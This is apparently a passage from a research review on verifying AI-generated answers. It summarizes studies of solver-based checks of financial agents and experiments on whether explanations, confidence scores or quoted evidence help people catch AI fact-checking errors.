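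A later system, described in *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It follows VeriFin's approach and adds rules for dates, units and definitions. On VeriFin's test questions, where filed data was available, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. The gains were small on two other sets, where the evidence was only a passage and a table. On one set, 89.0 percent of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 83.9 percent if it had accepted every answer. On the other, 92.1 percent were right, compared with 90.9 percent.

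Guan and colleagues also sorted 190 wrong answers by financial agents, which look up data and calculate over several steps. In 145 of them, the main fault was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Another 32 used a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two had an error in the accounting arithmetic. To measure the size of a segment of the machinery maker Caterpillar, one agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1 percent, though the right denominator, which it had also retrieved, gives 17.5 percent. Rerunning that calculation would reproduce the wrong figure. A single language model call categorized each error and no person checked the labels, but the share for arithmetic is so small that some mislabeling would make little difference to the overall pattern.

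A solver's record can also help a model correct its answers. When Hall and colleagues asked three models to revise rejected answers without any hint about what was wrong, the models corrected between 6.5 and 26.1 percent on the main test. With the solver's diagnosis, they corrected between 40.5 and 57.0 percent on the first try. The two conditions used different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough.

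### Whether people check better with the steps

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers in several countries, who wanted to know which sources a tool had checked, which search terms it had used and why it had picked its evidence. The fact-checkers publish their own work so that readers can repeat it. ProgramFC's questions, queries and answers would meet part of their demand. However, they preferred primary sources such as court documents and official data to secondary ones like Wikipedia. One of them also said that AI tools may have a justification for a verdict but no warrant, using "warrant" in its ordinary philosophical sense. The interviews did not test whether fact-checkers would catch more errors if they had the information they wanted.

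No published study appears to have tested whether people catch more wrong verdicts when they are given a reasoning program for a multi-hop claim. The most favorable related result comes from a study of mathematics, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), in which 125 participants looked for errors in solutions written by language models. They detected 73.5 percent with ordinary chain-of-thought text, 80.6 percent when the same kind of text was interactive, and 82.5 percent with an interactive program. Most of the gain came with the interactive display, and the program format added only 1.9 points. Readers can also check a math step by recomputing it, but they need a source to check who directed a film.

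The closest study of fact-checking is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Its assistant, like ProgramFC, splits a sentence into claims and searches for evidence on each. It then quotes the evidence, writes out its reasoning, and rates each claim and the whole sentence. In a test on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, the assistant alone was right on 87.7 percent, and the majority vote of crowd workers without help was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, the workers were right on 71.3 percent and the assistant on 60.5 percent.

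Jain and colleagues therefore gave those 280 sentences to workers and accepted the assistant's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. They also tried ten ways of showing the assistant's output to the workers. Explanations, confidence scores and verdicts made workers too ready to accept wrong ratings. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped when the assistant was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. As the workers gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them toward a verdict made their judgments worse.

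An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations written by a language model made people trust and rely on AI answers more, and catch fewer of the AI's errors, than the source document alone did. Showing people top-ranked passages instead lowered their reliance.

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm from explanations. They gave 208 lay participants eight claims each, with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants accepted wrong verdicts about 36 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. They cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But 83 percent of the group without explanations opened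 all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 percent of the other two, so the explanations replaced some of the reading. None of the groups saw the check broken into steps.

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 readers check statistical claims in an article with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a data table and a chart builder. Some ran the AI first and confirmed its answer by hand, some did the reverse, and others did both side by side. Their trust grew when the tools agreed and fell when the AI was inconsistent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tools made anyone more accurate.

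A program's record contains both the kind of information that helped people in these studies and the kind that misled them. For the *Arrival* claim, a display could show the question about the director and the passages retrieved for it, but hide the answer "Amy Adams" until the reader has named someone. A display that opens with a column of true and false values would be more like the ones that made the workers studied by Jain and colleagues too trusting.
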